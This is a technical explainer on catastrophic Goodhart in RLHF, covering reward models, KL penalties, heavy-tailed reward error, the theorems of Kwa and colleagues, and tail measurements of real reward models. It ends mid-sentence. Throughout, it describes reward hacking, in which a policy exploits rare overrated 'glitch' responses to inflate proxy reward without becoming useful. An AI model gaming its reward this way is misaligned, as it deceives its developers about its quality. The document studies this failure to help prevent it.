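# Heavy-tailed reward error and whether bounded preference objectives avoid catastrophic Goodhart

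## What do a proxy reward, a KL penalty and a win probability mean?

Catastrophic Goodhart is a training failure in which a language model scores very highly on the measure being maximised, yet its responses are no more useful than before training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) named the failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and studied it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers using RLHF fit a scoring model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well. The scoring model has errors, and the usual safeguard is a penalty for moving the language model too far from its original version. That penalty can fail when some of the errors are extreme. One possible remedy is to replace the score, which has no upper limit, with the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1.

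### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. These probabilities are called its policy. The reference policy, written π0, is the model before RLHF, normally after it has learned to imitate example answers. Writing such examples is slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons. In one of the survey's examples, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed, and the user preferred this second answer.

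The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects comparisons like this one to scores. It assumes that each response y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one response scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose the first response. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again, because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains.

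A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they chose the other.

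The sigmoid flattens out as the score gap grows. A gap of 10 corresponds to a win probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 20 changes only the fifth decimal place. Comparisons therefore carry almost no information about whether a large lead should be 10 or 20, but a policy that maximises the score itself gains twice as much from a lead of 20 as from a lead of 10.

### What the KL penalty charges for

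The next stage trains the policy on the learned score. In this role the score is the proxy reward, written U, because it stands in for the quality that developers actually want. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[U] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the new policy's responses. The second penalizes departure from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, which is the sum over all responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)). The fraction inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times likelier the response is under the new policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gave it one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the reference gave it one time in a million,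 the divergence is 13.8 nats. The penalty therefore grows slowly as the response becomes rarer under the reference policy. It is also an average over the new policy's responses, so a response that the policy gives 1% of the time contributes only 1% of its log ratio.

The KL weight β is the price per nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as setting how much reward it takes to justify moving a given distance from the reference. The best policy has an exact form:

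π*(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Since π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) equals Z π*(y), the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

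To see what β does, suppose the reference policy gives a response with proxy reward 0 with probability 0.9 and a response with proxy reward 1 with probability 0.1.

| KL weight β | Factor exp(1/β) | New probability of the higher-scoring response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Lowering β allows stronger optimisation, which can move the policy further from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They consider this a defect even when the reward is perfect, because the model can then produce only one text.

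According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty of this kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, and it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model is accurate there because, in the standard procedure, annotators judge pairs of responses from the reference policy, so it has been trained on plenty of text like that and little of anything else. But a language model gives practically any string of text at least a tiny probability, which the exponential factor can greatly increase.

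### True utility, reward error and Goodhart's law

To reason about the reward model's mistakes, Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into two parts:

U = V + X

V is the true utility, meaning how good the response really is, and is never observed directly during training. X is the reward error, the difference between the learned score and V. Once the reward model is trained, each response has a fixed score and therefore a fixed error, unlike the noise of a careless annotator. X is random only because the response is sampled, so its distribution is the spread of errors across the responses that the reference policy produces.

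Lambert gives two examples of positive error: verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone, and repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model's training. A reward model can be accurate on average and still make errors like these. Liu and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong thing to check, because optimisation concentrates on the responses where the error is large and positive. As the policy shifts, it also starts to produce text that was rare or absent in the comparisons.

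This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Kwa and colleagues quote the popular wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law covers failures of very different severity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a moderate one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score, which stood in for true utility, first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation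 as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The failure is moderate because a developer who stops at the peak of the curve still gets a better model than the one they started with.

In catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while true utility stays at the reference policy's level. Whether this can happen under a KL penalty depends on how often very large reward errors occur.

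### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how fast the probability of exceeding a threshold x shrinks as x grows. Three standard distributions behave quite differently:

| Threshold x | Standard normal | Exponential with mean 1 | Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000125 |

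Under the power law, doubling the threshold always divides the probability by eight. Under the normal distribution, going from 10 to 20 divides it by more than 10⁶⁵. The exponential and the power law give almost the same probability at 5 but differ by a factor of about 60,000 at 20, so a sample without any very large values may not be enough to distinguish them. The standard deviation doesn't reliably show how heavy the tail is either. It is about 0.87 for this power law, smaller than the normal distribution's 1, even though the power law has the heavier tail.

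Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases for every positive t. The power law meets this condition, though the growth may appear only at large x. With t = 0.1, the product is 0.02 at x = 100 and about 10³⁴ at x = 1,000. The normal distribution fails the condition for every t. The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, because the product shrinks to zero when t = 0.5. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed too, as is any distribution whose tail falls like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.

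The exponential is the threshold for a heavy tail because the constant Z in the optimal policy is the average of exp(U/β) over the reference policy's responses. If U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite at every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues proved that the policy can then reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has a heavy tail, because a model that accepts a limited length of text has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward or an error effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range. Whether a real reward model meets this definition is a matter of degree.

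### Preference models and win probabilities

A reward model scores one response at a time. A preference model takes two responses to the same prompt and returns the probability that the first is preferred. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. If y beats y' with probability 0.8, then y' beats y with probability 0.2, and a response compared with itself has a win probability of 0.5.

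Any reward model yields a preference model through the sigmoid, but not every preference model can be derived from a reward model. Munos and colleagues describe three equally large groups of people judging responses A, B and C. The first group always picks B over A, the second always picks A over C, the third always picks C over B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. On average, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. A preference model can represent this by storing the three probabilities, but no set of scores can, because it would have to put B above A, A above C, and C above B.

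A policy's win probability is the average probability, according to a preference model, that its response beats one from a stated opponent. Suppose that half of a policy's responses beat the opponent 90% of the time and the other half beat it 50% of the time. The win probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. This value depends on the opponent, which can be the fixed reference policy or another policy that is also learning, in which case training becomes a two-player game. Because a win probability always lies between 0 and 1, an error in the preference model can at most move it from 0 to 1, whereas an error in a reward model can add 10 or 10,000 to a score.

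That limit makes the idea attractive as a defence. Munos and colleagues write that optimising for preferences directly, without a learned scalar reward, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". By reward hacking they mean maximising a reward without doing what its designers intended. They make this claim in passing while reviewing earlier work, and they don't prove it. Kwa and colleagues lend the claim some support, since they expect a bounded reward function to prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

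There is also reason for doubt because developers have to learn the preference model from data too. Munos and colleagues concede that with a finite number of comparisons, its accuracy depends on how much data lies near the responses being compared. Suppose a preference model gives some odd kind of text a 99% chance of beating any ordinary answer, when real people would choose that text one time in ten. No probability in this model exceeds 1, but with a small enough KL weight, the policy that maximises win probability will still produce the odd text almost every time. So the ceiling may remove the failure, or it may only change the cause from rare, enormous errors to modest errors that consistently favour the same kind of text.

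## How can a policy earn unlimited proxy reward and be no more useful?

The KL penalty is an average that rises only slowly as responses become rarer under the reference policy. A policy can therefore take responses that the reference almost never gives, produce them one time in a thousand, and incur only a small penalty. If those responses score high enough, they can raise the average score to any level while the other 999 responses stay as they were. Kwa and colleagues formalised this argument in a series of theorems, which also cover when optimising a flawed score still helps.

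### Theorem 1: a higher mean at almost no cost

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean and doesn't yet involve a language model. For any target M, however large, and any KL allowance ε, however small, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy using an amount c, by which the mean score should rise, and a threshold t much larger than c. Let p(t) be the original probability of a score above t.

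1. Multiply the probabilities of all scores above t by one common factor, so that they add up to c/t, and shrink the rest slightly to compensate.
2. Every score above t is worth more than t, so the extra probability adds roughly (c/t) × t = c to the mean. If the original mean is zero, the gain is at least c − t p(t), and t p(t) goes to zero because the mean is finite.
3. The density ratio above t is (c/t)/p(t), so these scores add (c/t) log((c/t)/p(t)) to the KL divergence. That is less than (c/t) log(1/p(t)). The scores below t have become slightly less likely, which only lowers the total.
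4. A heavy tail eventually lies above every exponential. For any a > 0, then, p(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. It follows that log(1/p(t)) is less than at, and the cost is less than (c/t) × at = ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the cost goes to zero.

The table shows this construction with c = 10 for the power law, exponential and normal distributions introduced earlier. The mean rises by about 15 for the power law, whose scores above t average 1.5t, and by about 10 for the other two.

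| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, power law (nats) | KL cost, exponential (nats) | KL cost, normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.68 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 9.99 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 | 5,000,000 |

Under the power law, a score above 10,000 starts with a probability of one in a trillion. The new distribution raises this a billionfold, to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, because the logarithm of a billion is about 21 and is multiplied by the new probability. For the exponential, log(1/p(t)) equals t, which cancels the t in c/t, so the divergence approaches 10 nats as the threshold rises. For the normal distribution, log(1/p(t)) grows like t²/2, so the divergence keeps increasing with the threshold.

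### Theorem 2: what a light tail guarantees

Theorem 2 shows that if the original distribution is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. The table alone can't show this, because it doesn't rule out a cleverer construction that does better.

A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, shows why. For any positive λ, with μ the mean under the reference policy,

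gain in mean ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) log E[exp(λ(U − μ))]

where the average on the right is over the reference policy's responses. If U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every λ and the inequality is useless. If U is light-tailed, it is finite for at least some λ, and the gain has a ceiling. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the best choice of λ gives a ceiling of √(2σ² KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the same ceiling for every sub-Gaussian reward, roughly one whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. With σ = 1, a KL divergence of 8 nats allows a gain of at most 4, and a gain of 10 needs at least 50 nats, whatever the training algorithm. This fits the square-root growth that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. For tails between the normal and the exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra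 term proportional to the KL divergence, so it allows larger gains when the divergence is large.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the ceiling with an exact value for the gain of the best policy under the penalty. The formula for π* implies that this gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the new policy to the reference and one from the reference to the new policy. But this holds only when an optimal policy exists, and none exists when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed.

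### Theorem 3 and Corollary 1: from scores to language models

A language model affects its score only through the tokens it generates, one at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting. It relies on two facts about RLHF: adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the score depends only on the finished text.

The proof reweights whole responses, making each response that scores above t more likely by the same factor as in Theorem 1 and each response below t slightly less likely. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of responses equals the divergence between the distributions of scores. The corresponding policy gives each possible next token its probability under the new distribution given the preceding text. Sampling token by token from this policy reproduces the new distribution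 exactly, so generating responses one token at a time does not prevent the failure.

Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true utility V is light-tailed. By Theorem 3, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero. By Theorem 2, applied to V, true utility can barely rise when the divergence is that small. In the limit, these policies are no more useful than the reference policy. This holds regardless of how X and V are related.

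This result depends on V being light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a web version of the argument, points out that if V is heavy-tailed, its mean could go anywhere, even to minus infinity, because a small KL divergence then barely restricts it.

"Catastrophic" here means a return to the starting point, though the word may suggest something worse. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post in the same series, objected that a result no worse than not optimising sounds almost reassuring. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill entirely while learning another. If RLHF is what makes a model safe to use, getting no benefit from it is a bad outcome.

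### The three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. One kind, a glitch, is useless text that gets a high reward because of a flaw in the reward model.

| Response | Reference probability | True utility V | Proxy reward U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Glitch | 0.0001 | 0 | 10,000 |

The reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 responses exactly right. The reference policy's mean true utility is about 0.1, but glitches in the remaining responses add 1 to its mean proxy reward, bringing it to about 1.1.

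If the probability of glitches rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.0014 nats, which is 0.001 × log 10 from the glitches minus a small amount from the rest. Mean proxy reward rises from 1.1 to 10.1, while mean true utility stays at about 0.1. Making good responses more likely, with the same KL divergence, would have raised true utility to about 0.116 but added only 0.016 to the proxy reward, so the glitches raise the objective far more.

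The best policy under the penalty can be worked out for every KL weight:

| KL weight β | Probability of a glitch | Mean U | Mean V | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 2.8 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 0.015 | 146 | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6,878 | 0.031 | 5.7 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 10,000 | nearly 0 | 9.2 |

Glitches dominate the policy even at a KL weight of 1,000, which is far larger than the one-point difference between a good response and an ordinary one. No β makes this policy more useful than the reference. A response gains probability only if exp(U/β) is larger than the constant Z, and Z is always at least exp(1.1/β), because an average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average. Good responses score 1, which is below the glitch-inflated average of 1.1, so they lose probability at every β.

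With only three responses, U has a maximum and so no tail in the strict sense. Its mean cannot exceed 10,000, and the KL divergence needed for a given gain cannot be made arbitrarily small. The example shows the effect of one very large error, while Theorem 1 covers the case where errors have no maximum.

### Theorem 4: when true utility does rise

Optimising a flawed score works under more favourable conditions. Suppose that the true utility V and the reward model's error X are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that U has a continuous distribution. By Theorem 4, the true utility of the best policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero.

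The proof printed in the appendix assumes its conclusion in the last line, but the result follows from the form of the optimal policy. That policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), and

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

When V and X are independent, their joint distribution is also a product, so each factor reweights only its own variable. V therefore has the same distribution under the new policy as it would if V had been optimised directly with the same β. As β falls, exp(V/β) puts more weight on high values of V.

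Suppose true utility V and error X are normal with mean zero, V with variance 1 and X with variance 4. The reweighting shifts each variable's mean by its variance divided by β. At β = 0.5, mean V is 2 and mean X is 8, so four fifths of the apparent improvement is error. The policy's KL divergence is 10 nats, when 2 would have been enough to reach the same true utility. But the responses are still better, and mean V reaches 20 at β = 0.05.

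Theorem 4 needs a stronger condition than the one Kwa and colleagues state. It holds if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are, but their definition also counts an exponential tail as light. Suppose the error X is exponential with mean 1. The average of exp(X/β) is then β/(β − 1) when β is above 1 and infinite when β is 1 or less, in which case no optimal policy exists and the theorem's limit is undefined. If V is standard normal, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/β, which stays below 1 for as long as an optimal policy exists, while the mean of X grows without bound as β falls toward 1. At β = 1.01, mean V is 0.99 and mean X is 101. When β is below 1, a policy can keep raising X while leaving V unchanged, because each extra unit of reward adds about one nat of KL divergence and so increases the penalty by only about β. A hard cap on the KL divergence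 would still limit the gain, as Theorem 2 guarantees, but a penalty with β below 1 wouldn't.

### Is KL divergence to blame?

A policy can earn unlimited proxy reward without becoming more useful partly because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small even when the policy makes rare responses much more likely. A Rényi divergence of order 2 instead takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios dominate it. For the three power-law policies in the first table, it is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats. These values rise with the threshold, whereas the KL divergence fell to zero.

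Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence of any order above 1 does limit the gain in proxy reward, provided the reward's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions, though not power laws. But according to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* about the closely related chi-squared divergence, a policy that cannot make anything exponentially likelier is probably useful only if the reference policy is already capable. Theory for the usual KL penalty does not yet resolve the problem. The guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), for example, assume light-tailed noise, and the paper leaves heavy tails to future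 work.

Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems when there is no divergence penalty. In Theorems 5 and 6, Kwa and colleagues model optimisation as drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping only those with U ≥ t, where a higher threshold t means stronger optimisation. This could describe an agent that picks at random among all the options it finds acceptable. They again assume that V and X are independent.

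Under this rule, a response with true utility v passes if its error is at least t − v. How much a higher v improves its chances depends on the error distribution. At a threshold of 10, a response with v = 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with v = 0 if the error is standard normal, but only twice as likely if the error follows the power law. With power-law error, the better response is only 6% more likely to pass at a threshold of 100, and 0.06% more likely at 10,000. At such high thresholds, almost every response that passes does so because of one very large error, and its true utility makes almost no difference.

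Theorem 5 shows that, for heavy-tailed error X, mean true utility among the selected responses returns to the reference policy's mean as t grows. V must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. X must also be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. The proof rules out two other ways of reaching a high score. V could be very large by itself, but its lighter tail makes that much rarer than a very large X. V and X could also both be moderately large, but under a heavy tail that is less likely than one very large value.

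*When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a case in which mild selection raises true utility but harder selection brings it back to the mean, so a developer who tested only mild selection would not see the problem.

Theorem 6 assumes that the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows, which makes the error's tail lighter than every exponential. Mean V among the selected responses then rises without limit, provided V has a finite mean and no upper bound. Exponential error falls between the two theorems. With this error, a response with v = 2 has the same advantage at every high threshold, a factor of e², or about 7.4. If V is standard normal, its mean among the selected responses approaches 1, the same ceiling as under the KL penalty.

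### When errors depend on quality

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all require V and X to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this probably fails in practice. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of an expert judging a research proposal. The expert's opinion is usually sound, but superhumanly clever manipulation in the proposal breaks the usual relation between judgement and quality. Errors like that don't behave like random noise added to quality.

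A weaker condition, such as light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality, is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. Outside that range there is no error, so the reward model is unbiased everywhere and perfect on the best responses.

If we select for U ≥ 10, an excellent response can pass only if V itself is at least 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A mediocre response needs an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, which happens a few times in ten million. Practically every response that passes is therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of mean V at 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because among the mediocre responses those near V = 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Mean V is about 0.57 at a threshold of t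 = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. Their conclusion still holds. If the error had the same variance at every level of quality, mean V at t = 100 would be about 20, so removing the errors on the best responses makes the outcome far worse. With independent errors, excellent responses pass partly because the reward model overrates them as often and by as much as it overrates mediocre ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two kinds of dependence in full. In one, V and X are jointly normal with some covariance, and V varies more than X does. Selecting for U ≥ t then raises mean V in proportion to t, at the rate

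(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U)

Their assumption about the variances keeps this rate positive. Without it, the rate can be negative even when there is no heavy tail. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the reward model tends to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones. The rate is then −0.25, and selecting for a score of 100 gives a mean true utility of about −25. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that some kind of dependence between V and X explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true utility fall.

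Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case combines dependence with a heavy tail. True utility is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when true utility is smaller. Selecting for higher scores drives mean utility from 1 toward 0, its lowest possible value. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, mean utility among responses scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. Mean utility falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

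Independence lets V rise under light tails and stops it from falling below the reference level under heavy tails. When a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked what happens if utility and error are both heavy-tailed, Kwa answered that "it could be anything" without an assumption about how they are related. He expected real errors to have the heavier tail, in which case the result depends on what the most overrated responses are like.

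### Would training find these policies?

Kwa and colleagues use Theorems 1 and 3 to prove that bad policies exist, and they claim no more than that. Policies with a tiny KL divergence are only one of many families that score highly. Under heavy tails the objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. They think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too.

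RLHF also faces a practical obstacle, because it learns from responses that the current policy produces. In the power-law example, responses scoring above 10,000 initially have a probability of one in a trillion, so a training run would almost certainly never sample one unless training on less extreme high-scoring responses gradually made them more likely. The glitches in the three-response example are much easier to find, since a million samples from the reference policy would include about a hundred of them.

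*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that a bad policy could be hard to tell from the reference policy, because the two behave identically nearly all the time. A commenter on the post replied that if a handful of rewards are large enough to change what the policy learns, they should be trivial to catch as outliers during training. Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed the word "impossible" to "difficult". He remained worried about future training methods, which might optimise better and have internal rewards that people can't see.

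Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, which could make this failure more likely. If V is light-tailed, that target also limits true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think V would probably end up close to the reference policy's level. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the KL divergence, so to stay at the target the policy must exploit less often or let quality slip. Suppose mean proxy reward has reached 1,000, of which real quality contributes 1. Exploiting 10% less often would lower the mean by about 100, while giving up all the quality would lower it by 1.

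## Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and what happens in training when they do?

Whether the theorems describe a real danger depends on how high real reward models' scores go and how rare the highest-scoring responses are. Researchers have measured this by sampling many responses and by searching for overrated ones. Most of the tails they found look light, but these methods can miss the rare, high-scoring responses that matter.

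### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The second test is closer to RLHF because the theorems concern the tail of the scores under the reference policy, which doesn't write random tokens.

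They judged the tails using quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plots and the Hill estimator. A Q-Q plot shows each observed score against the value expected at its rank under a reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. When the reference is the exponential distribution, an upper end that curves upward indicates a heavier tail than the exponential, and one that flattens a lighter tail.

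The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)-th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law P(X > x) = 1/x^a, the result approaches 1/a, so the 1/x³ law gives about 0.33. Analysts repeat the calculation for many values of k and look for a range where the estimate stays roughly constant.

The Pythia scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on the Llama text did too, since the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. On random tokens, Starling's scores had a somewhat heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier in the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues considered this result compatible with either a light or a heavy tail and gave more weight to the result on the Llama text.

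Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's reward. After 1,000 rounds, the best input scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama would produce that input with a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one time in 10⁵⁸². Suppose a policy gives this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama:

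- KL divergence ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats
- gain in mean reward ≈ 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026

That is a very inefficient use of 13.35 nats. With the same amount, a policy could produce only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would all score more than 4.6 standard deviations above the mean if scores were normally distributed.

However, the search looked for high reward, while the theorems depend on reward relative to rarity. Suppose a sequence scores 100 and occurs one time in a million. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A search for the highest score could pass over this sequence for one that scores slightly higher but is far less likely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they covered very little of the space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.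 They also leave open the possibility that the private reward models behind the over-optimisation curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton have heavier tails than these open ones.

### What a light-looking sample can hide

The set of possible responses is finite, so a reward model can't be strictly heavy-tailed. It can still behave as if it were when a few rare responses dominate the average of exp(U/β) at the KL weight in use. In the three-response example, the policy produces mostly glitches at a KL weight of 1,000, but the same scores would do no harm at a KL weight of a million.

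Sample size limits what anyone can learn about those rare responses. If glitches make up one response in 10,000, a sample of 16,000 has a 20% chance of containing none. If they make up one in a million, the chance is 98%.

Light-tailed scores also don't guarantee light-tailed errors. The error X is the score U minus the true utility V, so it can be enormous while the score is ordinary if the true utility is very negative. For example, if a response would do great harm (V = −10,000) and the reward model scores it 0, the error is +10,000, but it can't be detected from the distribution of scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a light-tailed U could conceal heavy tails in both V and X, though they consider this unlikely. If V has no heavy tail on its low side, we can infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores, because a very large X then requires a very large U. A light-tailed proxy reward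 does rule out the mechanism of Theorem 1, whatever the distribution of errors.

The Hill estimator always returns a positive number, even for a normal distribution. The top 1% of a normal distribution gives about 0.13, which could pass for a power law with an exponent near 8. Adding 10 to every score lowers that estimate to about 0.03, although this changes no Bradley-Terry prediction. The estimator is also designed for power laws, and on a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, it falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The downward bend in the exponential Q-Q plot is therefore better evidence about Starling than the unsettled Hill estimate.

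Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, showed how easily such estimates mislead. Four language models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier gave every completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou then fitted a standard family of tail shapes to the scores above a high threshold. The family's one shape parameter, the tail index, is 1/a for a power law and zero for an exponential tail. For the raw probabilities, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2, as heavy as a power law whose mean is infinite or only just finite. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so it has no such tail. After Zhou converted each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), the index fell to between −0.18 and 0.

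Small samples caused a separate error. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. At that threshold, the 16,000 Llama texts would provide 800 scores. Zhou considers the 2024 conclusion consistent with these results. The ceiling at 1 does not affect that conclusion because Kwa and colleagues used raw, unbounded rewards.

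Zhou's conversion kept the completions in the same order but greatly changed how heavy the tail appeared. Whether a reward is heavy-tailed therefore depends on its scale, and the relevant scale is the one training maximises. This makes some published tail indices hard to compare. For example, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts rewards r between 0 and 1 to 1/(1 − r) before applying the Hill estimator. The result measures how densely responses cluster near the maximum score, not whether scores are practically unbounded.

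### Newer reward models

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for a given prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, which is light-tailed, and reports evidence that this is reasonable. The largest recent measurement is in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada used six reward models from near the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems, where a response is either correct or wrong.

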